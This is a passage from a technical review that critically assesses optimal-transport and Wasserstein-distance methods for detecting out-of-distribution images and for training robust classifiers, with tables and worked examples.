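| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 97.5 | 89.8 | >99.99 | 99.9 |

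The paper's text puts its method ahead in every case, but on resized TinyImageNet ODIN has a higher AUROC than the binary version. (The binary version still has the better FPR95 there, 0.95% against 4.30%.)

A bigger concern is how good the other numbers are, since in five of the ten WOOD results not one unfamiliar image passed the threshold. The likely reason is that the training outliers and the test outliers came from the same dataset. According to the instructions published with the code for *WOOD*, the training command takes one normal dataset and one OOD dataset, for example CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet, and the program tests the model as it trains. A network that has trained on both photographs and house numbers should be able to tell them apart, but this is little evidence that it can detect a third kind of image. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their test outliers separate from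 their training outliers for this reason.

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector do not retrain the classifier on outliers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having such data. Comparing the method with outlier exposure on the same outliers would isolate the effect of the Wasserstein term, but the paper does not include this experiment. Suitable outliers are also hard to find in practice. In *W-DOE*, a later method, Wang, Han and colleagues warn that auxiliary outliers often do not fully represent the real ones. Some methods generate outliers instead.

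*WOOD* also proves that, with enough training data, the loss of the trained network approaches the lowest achievable loss. The guarantee covers outliers from the same distribution as the training outliers, and it is loose. One of its terms is

2(1 − m)/m · √(log(1/δ)/(2N_in))

where m is the smallest probability that the network gives any class on a normal image, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Successful training drives m towards zero. With m = 0.001, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 11, whereas guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

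### OTOD: treating a feature vector as a distribution

Other detectors leave the network as it is and only change the score. Gao, He and Pu (2025), in *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function*, propose one called OTOD, which uses an image's features, logits and softmax probabilities. It scales each of these vectors to unit length and computes

S(v) = −min[ W1(v, u), W1(v, o) ]

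where o is a vector of zeros and u is "a mean vector". The final score is the average of the three values, and here a higher score means more normal.

A vector of unit length is not a probability distribution. The squares of its entries sum to 1, the entries themselves generally do not, and logits can be negative. The zero vector has no mass to transport. The formula does make sense if W1 treats the entries of each vector as a sample of numbers, as standard software for one-dimensional data does. W1 then compares the sorted entries, and the distance to the zero vector is just the average absolute entry. For softmax probabilities scaled to unit length, that average is

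1 / (K √(Σᵢ pᵢ²))

which ranks images exactly as the dynamic score from *WOOD* does.

How u is defined matters more than the brief description suggests. If u repeats the average of the vector's own entries, a softmax vector that gives every class the same probability lies at distance 0 from u and gets the best possible score, even though it doesn't indicate what the image shows. If u has 1/K in every position, this does not happen. With either definition, sorting discards which feature each number belongs to, so shuffling the features would leave the score unchanged. That fits poorly with the stated aim of using the geometry of the network's representations.

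Gao and colleagues tested OTOD on six unfamiliar datasets with two networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28. They mainly compared it with GEN, which scores a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities. Each table cell gives average AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent. Gao and colleagues do not specify which class counts as positive for FPR95.

| Normal data and network | OTOD | GEN | Largest softmax probability |
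|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.40 / 34.49 | 90.31 / 41.68 | 89.91 / 38.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 91.53 / 31.93 | 91.65 / 44.44 | 91.05 / 37.67 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.02 / 55.14 | 79.99 / 56.49 | 78.56 / 57.44 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 81.11 / 55.50 | 81.20 / 54.97 | 80.04 / 55.67 |

Gao and colleagues highlight OTOD's FPR95 gains of 7.19 and 12.51 points over GEN on CIFAR-10, but GEN was not the strongest baseline on that measure. With ResNet-18, the largest softmax probability did better than GEN, and OTOD beat it by 4.19 points. With WideResNet-28, the Mahalanobis detector reached 34.56%, 2.63 points behind OTOD. OTOD shows no clear gain on CIFAR-100.

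The AUROC lead of 0.09 points over GEN is too small to mean much. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, found that detection metrics were unstable even across three variations of the same architecture. The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 also contain an error, because the Mahalanobis and Gram baselines have identical figures on all six datasets.

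The features contribute least. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, they reached an AUROC of 74.54% alone, below the 78.56% of the largest softmax probability. Adding the logits raised the features' score to 77.98%, and then adding the softmax probabilities raised it to 80.02%. Gao and colleagues do not report a score for the softmax probabilities alone, so it is unclear whether the features and logits improve on it. They also soften the softmax probabilities by dividing the logits by 3 on CIFAR-100 and by 10 on CIFAR-10, which could explain some of the difference from the largest-softmax baseline.

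The paper's theorem, which covers only the feature part, has the form

(average S on normal data) − (average S on OOD data) ≤ constant × ‖μᵢ − μ_ood‖

where μᵢ and μ_ood are the mean features of a known class and of the OOD data. Gao and colleagues conclude that the score can detect pronounced shifts. But this is an upper bound, and a score that gave every image the same value would satisfy it. A guarantee of detection would need a lower bound. The proof has a gap as well. Its last step replaces a distance that does not involve μ_ood with a constant times ‖μᵢ − μ_ood‖, and no fixed constant allows this when the two means are very close.

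### A Wasserstein loss for road scenes

A self-driving car has to detect which part of an image is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025) trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, to flag unfamiliar objects without any auxiliary outliers. They used the Wasserstein distance only as part of the training loss, not as the anomaly score.

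Their network replaces the softmax function with evidential deep learning. Each logit becomes a non-negative amount of evidence eᵢ, with negative logits set to zero. For C classes,

S = Σᵢ eᵢ + C, pᵢ = (eᵢ + 1)/S, U = C/S

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and U is the pixel's uncertainty. With the 19 street-scene classes used here, a pixel with no evidence has U = 1. If it has 171 units of evidence for road and none for anything else, U falls to 0.1 and the probability of road is 0.91. If two classes share the 171 units equally, each has a probability of 0.46 but U is still 0.1. Unlike the largest probability, U therefore separates a lack of evidence from a conflict between classes.

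The Wasserstein loss compares the predicted probabilities with the one-hot label of the correct class y. There is again only one transport plan, and with a cost of 0 or 1 the loss is 1 − p_y. This is the binary distance from *WOOD*, except that training minimises it on normal pixels. Brosch and colleagues argue that the usual squared error makes networks overconfident by pushing predictions towards one-hot vectors. The Wasserstein loss, they say, avoids this by taking the geometry of probability vectors into account.

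That explanation is doubtful. The loss 1 − p_y is also smallest for a one-hot prediction, and its slope stays at 1 in size as p_y approaches 1, while the slope of the squared error (1 − p_y)² shrinks toward 0. At p_y = 0.9, the squared error's slope is only 0.2 in size. Perhaps the loss helps because it builds up more evidence for ordinary pixels, which lowers their U and makes the unfamiliar ones stand out.

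In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026), the same group varies the order of the distance from W1 to W3, expecting higher orders to emphasise large errors. With a cost of 0 or 1 between classes, higher orders instead reduce the relative difference between large and small errors. The distance of order q is the error, 1 − p_y, raised to the power 1/q, so errors of 0.01 and 0.5 become 0.22 and 0.79 under W3, which are much closer in ratio. The expectation is correct if the loss instead transports the whole distribution over probability vectors that the evidence defines (a Dirichlet distribution) onto the one-hot label, at a cost that grows with the error. The two versions are the same for W1.

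The table gives the AUPR in per cent on three sets of road images for the convolutional network DeepLabV3+. LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21 show objects lying on the road, and RoadAnomaly21 shows more varied anomalies, such as animals and unusual vehicles. The Dice term rewards overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Detector | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle21 | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|
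| Largest softmax probability | 30.1 | 15.7 | 28.0 |
| Softmax entropy | 47.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Evidential, squared error only | 25.7 | 1.6 | 33.4 |
| Evidential, W1 only | 47.5 | 4.1 | 39.7 |
| W1 and squared error | 53.2 | 20.2 | 50.5 |
| W1, squared error and Dice | 47.4 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| W2, squared error and Dice | 62.9 | 7.1 | 57.9 |

Replacing squared error with W1 helped on all three sets, and combining the two helped further. On RoadAnomaly21, the improvement over the softmax scores is large. On RoadObstacle21, the W2 setting that Brosch and colleagues chose for their main comparison has less than half the AUPR of the largest softmax probability, although they mention particularly clear gains there in their conclusion. On LostAndFound, this setting has a high AUPR, but to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels it flags 49.0% of the normal ones, compared with 33.2% for the largest softmax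 probability.

The results are also very sensitive to the settings. Raising the weight of the Dice term from 0.75 to 0.80 reduced the W2 result on LostAndFound from 62.9% to 27.4%. Some of the detailed results are unusable because the W1 figures for RoadAnomaly21 and a fourth set, Fishyscapes, are exact copies of those for RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound. The claim that squared error often beats the Wasserstein loss on Fishyscapes relies partly on a copied number.

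Detection improved, but ordinary segmentation became much worse. Segmentation is usually measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. DeepLabV3+ scored 80.1% with normal training but averaged 56.1% across the W2 settings, none of which exceeded 62.7%. A car using a W2-trained network would be much worse at recognising familiar objects, even though it would notice some unfamiliar ones better.

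SegFormer, a transformer network, lost only about 3.4 points from 84.0%. Its logits were much lower, and about 12% of pixels had only negative values, which would have left those pixels with no evidence, so Brosch and colleagues used a smooth function that always gives some evidence. With W3, SegFormer's best settings reached an AUPR of 47.9% on LostAndFound, 42.1% on RoadObstacle21 and 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21. The comparison with softmax scores covers only DeepLabV3+, so SegFormer's higher numbers on the last two datasets may come more from the network than from the loss.

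## How well does optimal transport on image features detect unfamiliar images?

Softmax probabilities keep only part of what a network has computed about an image. The features one layer earlier contain more, and the distance between two feature vectors provides a natural ground cost. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build on this in a method called POT, which scores a batch of m test images together:

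1. For each class j, average the features of its training images. This average, ηⱼ, is the prototype of the class, and its mass is the class's share of the training data.
2. Compute the features zᵢ of each test image, and give each image a mass of 1/m.
3. Use the Sinkhorn algorithm to find a smoothed plan T between the test images and the prototypes, with Euclidean distance as the ground cost.
4. Work out each image's share of the total cost, aᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − ηⱼ‖.
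5. Create a "virtual outlier" for each class, ηⱼ* = ηⱼ + ω(M − ηⱼ), where M is the average feature vector of the batch and ω is greater than 1.
6. Transport the batch to the virtual outliers in the same way, which gives a second cost aᵢ*. The anomaly score is aᵢ − aᵢ*.

Transporting the batch to prototypes is faster than transporting it to every training image. A random subset would also be faster, but unlike prototypes, it could miss whole classes, and normal images from those classes would then look unfamiliar.

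The virtual outliers are meant to help detect unfamiliar images that lie close to the normal ones. Each lies on the line from a prototype through the batch mean, beyond the mean. Unfamiliar images shift the batch mean towards them, so the line points roughly towards them too. Suppose there is one normal class, with its prototype at 0. Half the batch consists of images from this class, spread evenly from −1 to +1, and the other half consists of unfamiliar images at +1. The batch mean is then 0.5, and ω = 2 puts the virtual outlier at 1. A normal image at −1 and an unfamiliar one at +1 are equally far from the prototype, but their distances from the virtual outlier are 2 and 0, so their scores per unit of mass are −1 and +1.

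Ke and colleagues plotted two examples in which the virtual outliers cut FPR95, from 9.06% to 0.89% on CIFAR-100 and from 34.48% to 0.67% on ImageNet. POT's average FPR95 is much higher, so these were probably easy cases.

### Results on near and far datasets

Ke and colleagues tested POT on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides unfamiliar datasets into near and far. In the original version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near images differ from the normal ones only in what they show, while far images also differ obviously in style. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the near datasets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far datasets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

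Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found this distinction hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes cover so much. They instead called a dataset near if existing detectors did badly on it. They also compared about 40 methods and found that none was best overall, since some of the best methods on ImageNet did poorly on the CIFAR collections.

The table shows POT's CIFAR-100 results as percentages, averaged over the datasets in each group. NAC-UE checks whether a network's neurons are in states that were common on the training data. DDE estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test images and the training data.

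| Detector | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POT | 96.70 | 14.35 | 86.51 | 44.28 |
| DDE | 95.14 | 23.22 | 80.83 | 61.78 |
| NAC-UE | 86.98 | 39.95 | 75.67 | 71.81 |
| GEN | 79.59 | 57.04 | 81.27 | 54.23 |
| Largest softmax probability | 77.83 | 58.52 | 80.21 | 54.84 |

POT has the best average in every column. On the far datasets, the next-best method is DDE, which also uses the test images as a set. Both do much better there than every method that scores images one at a time, so much of POT's advantage on these datasets may come from using the whole batch. DDE has a lower FPR95 than POT on digits (0.01% against 0.98%) and house numbers (0.23% against 2.13%).

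The near results are better evidence for POT itself, because DDE does no better on them than GEN, which scores images one at a time. Most of POT's gain comes from CIFAR-10, where its AUROC is 87.5%, against 81.3% for the next best method. On Tiny ImageNet, its lead over nearest neighbours is only 2.2 points.

Results on ImageNet are more mixed. The next table compares POT's AUROC with that of the best of the 21 other methods. The figures come from the full results in the paper's 2024 preprint. ASH removes many of a network's activations and adjusts the rest, ViM combines features with logits, and RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector.

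| Unfamiliar data | POT, vision transformer | Best rival | POT, ResNet-50 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 99.38 | 97.10 (DDE) | 99.45 | 97.04 (ASH) |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 95.60 | 92.35 (Mahalanobis) | 93.45 | 93.31 (ASH) |
| Textures (far) | 95.36 | 94.17 (NAC-UE) | 95.58 | 97.96 (ViM) |
| SSB-hard (near) | 80.39 | 76.29 (DDE) | 83.37 | 73.11 (ASH) |
| NINCO (near) | 87.51 | 87.28 (RMDS) | 78.13 | 83.37 (ASH) |

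With ResNet-50, four methods beat POT on Textures and eleven beat it on NINCO, including the largest softmax probability, which scored 79.98%. POT's average FPR95 on the far datasets was 19.89%, slightly worse than ASH's 19.67%.

POT seems less sensitive than ASH to the network it runs on. On the far datasets, ASH averages 95.8% with ResNet-50 but only 51.3%, close to guessing, with the vision transformer. When Ke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in three other ways, ASH's FPR95 rose to between 57% and 79%, while POT's stayed between 19.6% and 22.7%. POT can also run without training data if the weights of the network's last layer replace the class averages. On CIFAR-100, this substitution lowered its AUROC by about two points on both groups of datasets.

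### How much depends on the batch

Since POT scores images together, an image's score depends on which other images are in the batch. With only one image, there is again a single possible plan, and the cost aᵢ is the average distance to all the prototypes. The virtual outliers do not help either. The batch mean is then the image itself, so each virtual outlier is ω − 1 times as far from the image as its prototype is. The score becomes

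s(z) = (2 − ω) × (average distance from z to the prototypes)

If ω is exactly 2, every image scores zero. If ω is larger, the images furthest from the training data get the lowest scores.

POT's default batch has 512 images. With the vision transformer on ImageNet, its average AUROC falls to 93.18% for batches of 32. Ke and colleagues count this as a win over NAC-UE, which does not need a batch, but they refer to NAC-UE's results on CIFAR-100. The matching figure appears to be NAC-UE's average of 93.13% on the far ImageNet datasets with the same transformer. If so, POT's lead shrinks from 3.65 points at 512 images to 0.05 at 32.

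The prototypes' fixed masses also constrain the matching. If the ImageNet classes are about equally large, each prototype must receive about 0.1% of the batch's mass. One image in a batch of 512 holds almost 0.2%, so some of its mass must go to a wrong class even if the image is a perfect example of its own class. In a batch of 32, each image's mass must be spread over at least 32 classes. An unusual mix of classes makes this worse. If a camera records only dogs for an hour, nearly all the mass in its batches must go to the wrong prototypes. Ke and colleagues drew their batches at random from the test set, so the normal images had roughly the same mix of classes as the training data.

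The tests also suit the virtual outliers. Each test mixes normal images with a single unfamiliar dataset, so the unfamiliar images are likely to shift the batch mean in a consistent direction. If they came from many sources, their shifts might partly cancel out.

POT's lead may also depend on the share of unfamiliar images in each batch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ImageNet test has 45,000 normal images, while SSB-hard has 49,000 unfamiliar images and NINCO has 5,879. An average batch of 512 therefore contains about 267 unfamiliar images in the SSB-hard test and about 59 in the NINCO test. POT's lead is much larger on SSB-hard with both networks. The datasets differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the share is responsible, but few applications would have batches in which half the images are unfamiliar.

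A threshold is also hard to set when scores depend on the batch. In the one-class example, a batch of only normal images has its mean at 0, so the virtual outlier coincides with the prototype and every image scores 0. A threshold just above 0 would accept them all. In the mixed batch, the same threshold would reject a quarter of the normal images, those between 0.5 and 1, because they are closer to the virtual outlier than to the prototype. Ke and colleagues computed FPR95 from the scores of normal images in mixed batches. A user could set the threshold this way only by already knowing which images were normal.

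Ke and colleagues used examples of unfamiliar images even to choose ω and the amount of smoothing. For CIFAR-100, they used 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from categories that did not appear in the test. For ImageNet, they used 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test datasets. The benchmark provides these images to every method, so the comparison is fair, but a user would need similar examples to choose these settings.

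Zhang and colleagues also describe a harder version of the benchmark, in which blurred, restyled or newly collected pictures of known classes count as normal. All the methods they tried performed poorly on it. Ke and colleagues used only the standard version. POT could do especially badly on the harder one, because a batch of blurred photographs would shift the batch mean much as a batch of unfamiliar objects does.

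### Scoring the plan instead of the cost

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), a group that includes several of POT's developers, ignore the cost and look at where each image's mass goes. They transport the test images to all n training images, each of which has mass 1/n. For test image i, they turn its row of the plan into a probability distribution and take the entropy:

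qⱼ = Tᵢⱼ / Σₖ Tᵢₖ

s(zᵢ) = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

Most of a normal image's mass should go to a few similar training images, which gives a low entropy. An unfamiliar image resembles no training image in particular, so its mass should spread more evenly, giving a higher entropy.

This score depends on the batch even more than POT does. With m test images, each has mass 1/m, but no training image can receive more than 1/n. Every qⱼ is therefore at most m/n, and every entropy lies between log(n/m) and log n. For a single test image, these limits are equal, so every image gets the same score. With 32 test images and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, each test image must spread its mass over at least 1,563 training images. Each class has only 500, so even the most typical image must send mass to at least four classes.

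The score also needs the right amount of smoothing. Feng and colleagues prove that all the entropies converge to log n as smoothing increases, so too much smoothing makes the scores nearly useless. They would also be nearly useless with no smoothing. If n is a multiple of m and the optimal plan is unique, it gives each test image n/m training images of its own, so every entropy is log(n/m).

Within these limits, the method works well. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it had a lower FPR95 than the other methods on all five unfamiliar datasets, by margins ranging from 1 point on house numbers to 24 points on one of the scene datasets. These results use contrastive training, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes others apart. Feng and colleagues assumed that the detector has the whole test set at once, whereas the other methods score images one at a time.

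Feng and colleagues treat telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 as the hard case. The entropy score reached an AUROC of 84.22%, compared with 70.10% for nearest neighbours on the same contrastive features. Nearest neighbours did better with ordinary training, at 76.94%, which cuts the entropy score's lead to about 7 points. The entropy score's FPR95 was still 77%, so most CIFAR-10 images passed as normal. Feng and colleagues also split the test set into batches, and their method beat SSD, a Mahalanobis-type detector, only with more than 32 images per batch.

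The paper also reports that removing optimal transport lowers the AUROC on this task from 84.22% to 54.35%. This drop overstates the contribution of optimal transport, because the version without it performs much worse than simply measuring the distance to the nearest neighbours.

### Transport as a source of outliers

A detector can score each image separately, without depending on the batch, if the network learns about outliers during training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this method, called outlier exposure, reached 88.3% on the near datasets for CIFAR-100, slightly above POT's 86.5%, but only 81.4% on the far datasets. Its training outliers came from other ImageNet categories, so they resembled Tiny ImageNet much more than they resembled digits or house numbers. For the full ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the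 test data.

Researchers have used optimal transport both to find outliers in unlabelled data and to generate new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the first approach. The method uses a labelled dataset and an unlabelled one that contains both normal and unfamiliar images. A second output of the network gives each image a probability for each of 1,024 or 2,048 clusters. The Sinkhorn algorithm then assigns images to clusters so that every cluster receives equal mass.

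An image's mass depends on its energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. The energy is high when the network responds strongly to the image. Images with high energy tend to go to one cluster, while the others spread over many. If enough images in a cluster belong to one known class, its unlabelled images receive that label and join the normal training data. The network learns to give nearly uniform predictions for the remaining images, as in outlier exposure. At test time, the anomaly score uses only the energy, not transport.

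An earlier method, which sorted images by ordinary clustering, had an FPR95 of 36.22% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 75.45% with CIFAR-100. The full method lowered these to 8.53% and 41.05%. On CIFAR-10, giving the earlier method the new energy score lowered its FPR95 to 21.57%, more than half of the total improvement. Replacing clustering with transport lowered it to 11.39%, and adding a contrastive loss lowered it to 8.53%. The unlabelled training images came from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplied one of the six test datasets, so part of the test was not entirely new to the network.

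#### Mixing images across transport boundaries

Tang and colleagues generate outliers instead of looking for them. An autoencoder first turns each training image into a vector yᵢ. The method then transports a continuous distribution, such as Gaussian noise, onto these vectors. The optimal map sends a random point z to whichever yᵢ has the largest value of

⟨yᵢ, z⟩ + hᵢ

where ⟨yᵢ, z⟩ is the dot product. The method adjusts the numbers hᵢ until every training vector receives the same amount of noise.

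This divides the space of noise into regions, one for each training image. At the boundary between two regions, the destination jumps from one image to the other. The method keeps the boundaries where the two training vectors point in the most different directions. For each of these, it averages the two vectors, using weights determined by the transport, and decodes the result into an image with features of both.

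These mixtures make up half of each training batch, and a loss pushes the network's predictions for them towards uniform probabilities. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would do the opposite.) The table shows a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence in per cent. VOS is an earlier method that generates outliers from unlikely regions of the feature space.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Transport mixtures | VOS | Outlier exposure |
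|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (normal) | 98.0 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| House numbers | 84.2 | 13.2 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 81.0 | 80.9 |
| Noise | 85.6 | 16.2 | 51.4 | 10.1 |

Confidence on house numbers drops sharply, to near its 10% minimum. The drop is much smaller on CIFAR-100, the near dataset. When CIFAR-100 was the normal data, confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 56% to 62%.

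Average confidence also doesn't measure how well the method detects unfamiliar images, because it doesn't show how much the scores of individual normal and unfamiliar images overlap. Test error on normal images rose from 5.8% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 27.7% on CIFAR-100, although Tang and colleagues write that the method does not sacrifice accuracy on these images.

#### Generating outliers at the edge of a class

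The most recent of these methods, by Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, looks for places just outside the training data. It gives any feature vector z an energy based on its distances to the n training vectors:

E(z) = −ε log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε) )

This equals the smallest possible value of

Σᵢ wᵢ d(z, zᵢ) + ε Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The first term is the cost of moving the mass of z to the training vectors, and the second penalises an uneven spread. Unlike in POT, no training vector has to receive a fixed amount, so the energy of z does not depend on a batch.

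The energy also fixes the problem that the average distance had with a single input. As ε approaches 0, the energy becomes the distance to the nearest training vector, and for very large ε it becomes the average distance to all of them. With training data at −1 and +1 and ε = 1, the anomaly at 0 has an energy of 1 and a training point has 0.57, so the anomaly correctly scores higher.

Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation, despite its name, computes this energy without Sinkhorn iterations. Sun and Liu acknowledge that, with squared Euclidean distance, the energy ranks points exactly as a standard Gaussian kernel density estimate does. Any difference between the two must come from the choice of distance or of ε, which sets the kernel's width. Sun and Liu also connect the energy to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution within a given transport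 distance of the data.

To generate an outlier, the method picks one of the training vectors with the highest energy and adds random noise to produce several candidates. It discards candidates whose energy is too low or whose direction differs too much from a vector that represents the class. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then turns the remaining candidate with the highest energy into a picture. Filtering by direction raised the purity of the top 250 candidates (how far they belonged to the intended class) from 0.38 to 0.82.

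Sun and Liu trained classifiers with these pictures and compared the results with those from other ways of generating outliers. With a 100-class subset of ImageNet as the normal data, their method's average FPR95 was 15.3%, against 33.9% for NCIS, the best competitor they ranked. They left two other methods, GOOD and BOOD, out of the ranking because no official code was available, but these came much closer. GOOD has a published figure of 17.7% on the ImageNet subset, and BOOD does better than their method on CIFAR-100, at 10.7% against 12.4%.

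The CIFAR-100 test also includes LSUN-R, a dataset of resized scene pictures that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark because its obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Sun and Liu's method has an FPR95 of 3.5% on LSUN-R, compared with 47.5% on ordinary photographs of places. A robust version of their training lowered the average FPR95 to 14.8% on the ImageNet subset but raised it to 13.0% on CIFAR-100, though they describe the change as a small but consistent improvement.

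Their experiment on time series gives a cleaner comparison, because they changed only the artificial anomalies used to train an existing detector, CARLA. Across five datasets, the average AUPR was 0.312 with anomalies from the new method, 0.291 with those chosen by nearest-neighbour distance, 0.280 with those chosen by kernel density, and 0.267 with CARLA's own. But the new method did worse on SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment plant, where it reached 0.369 while CARLA's own anomalies and the nearest-neighbour ones both reached 0.402.

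## How is the Wasserstein distance used to make classifiers robust?

Researchers also use optimal transport to make the classifier itself more robust. "Robust" has several meanings in this work. A classifier can be called robust if it still performs well when the distribution of its inputs shifts, or if its label for an image stays the same when a little brightness moves between pixels. An estimate of the Wasserstein distance is robust if a few bad samples cannot change it much.

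### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data P. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the average loss on the worst distribution Q within a certain distance of P:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)], where W2(P, Q)² ≤ ρ

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, ℓ(θ, z) is the loss on example z, and ρ is the largest mean squared distance by which an imaginary adversary may move the training examples. The adversary can change the images but not their labels.

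Nobody can search through all distributions, but Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual form that treats each example z₀ separately:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γρ + E_P[φ(θ, z₀)] )

φ(θ, z₀) = max over z of ( ℓ(θ, z) − γ‖z − z₀‖² )

The adversary now moves each example to wherever the loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved, is largest. Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty γ instead of the budget ρ, and train as follows:

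1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, take 15 gradient steps that increase the loss minus the penalty. Call the result ẑ.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on ẑ, keeping the original label.
4. Repeat with the next example.

This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

For example, suppose the loss is z² and the training data are the points 1 and 2, so the average loss is 2.5. With γ = 2, the adversary doubles each point, to 2 and 4. The average loss rises to (4 + 16)/2 = 10, and the mean squared move is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. With γ = 10, the points move only to 1.11 and 2.22. With γ = 1 or less, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, so the adversary would move the points without limit.

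The dual form also certifies that, for any budget ρ, the worst-case loss on the training data is at most γρ plus the average of φ. In the example with γ = 2, φ is 2 for the first point and 8 for the second, so its average is 5. For a budget of 2.5, the certified bound is 2 × 2.5 + 5 = 10, exactly the loss the adversary achieved. For a budget of 1, the bound is 7, slightly above the true worst case of 6.66.

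The certificate needs an extra error term to cover new data from the same source, and this term grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term may make the bound too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. The certificate also requires the exact maximum in φ. Gradient steps reliably find it only if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough (above 1 in the example).

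In their experiments on handwritten digits, 98% of the training examples met this condition. Every method in the comparison classified at least 99% of the unaltered test digits correctly, and theirs made the fewest errors under small attacks. Under large attacks, it did worse than other kinds of adversarial training, which also train on altered examples.

#### An average budget is harder to defend against

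Most robustness tests limit how far each image may change. A Wasserstein constraint limits only the average change, so an adversary can make small changes to images that are near a class boundary and larger changes to the others. Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and the nearest inputs that it gets wrong are at distances of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2. If each image may move by at most 1, the adversary can flip only the first two, and accuracy falls to 50%. If the average move may be 1, the four moves can total 4. Flipping the first three images uses 3, and the remaining 1 is enough to flip half the mass of the fourth, so accuracy falls to 12.5%.

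Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a real CIFAR-10 classifier in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. They measured the size of a change by the largest change in any pixel and set the limit at 8/255 of the full brightness range. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Limit on the changes | Four-image example | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 100 | 84.6 |
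| Same limit for every image | 50 | 55.5 |
| W2 budget | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| W1 budget | 12.5 | 12.9 |

The CIFAR-10 figures measured under attack are upper bounds, since a better attack might find closer errors. Even so, a good result in a standard robustness test does not imply robustness to every distribution within the same Wasserstein distance.

Le and colleagues also prove that the worst-case cross-entropy can rank two classifiers in the opposite order to their worst-case accuracy. For example, with ten classes, a network can classify an input correctly by giving the correct class a probability just over 10% and the others slightly less, but its cross-entropy is then about 2.3. A network that gives almost 50% each to the correct class and one wrong class, with the wrong class slightly ahead, misclassifies the input with a cross-entropy of only about 0.69. They also found such reversals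 between networks trained on CIFAR-10. A low certified loss is still useful, because every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. A worst-case loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 29%.

#### What happens when the penalty is small

A large γ makes the adversary's problem easy to solve but also weakens the adversary, as the move from 1 to 1.11 shows. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that any γ large enough for the guarantee would leave deep networks with almost no protection. With a smaller γ, the gradient steps can stop at a point that is the best only among nearby points.

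Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use optimal transport to detect some of these failures. In one of their examples, gradient steps move the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. Swapping the two destinations would reduce the total to 28.0 without changing the losses there, so the original moves cannot have been the adversary's best.

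They propose two remedies. Multi-start particle ascent lets each example in a batch take over a destination that another example found, and then continues the gradient steps. The second method trains a network to move the examples, and the network's design ensures that swapping destinations between examples can't reduce the total squared distance. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The attacks may change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected set of test photographs.

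| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | CIFAR-10.1 | Blur, noise and other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| Same limit for every image | 90.1 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
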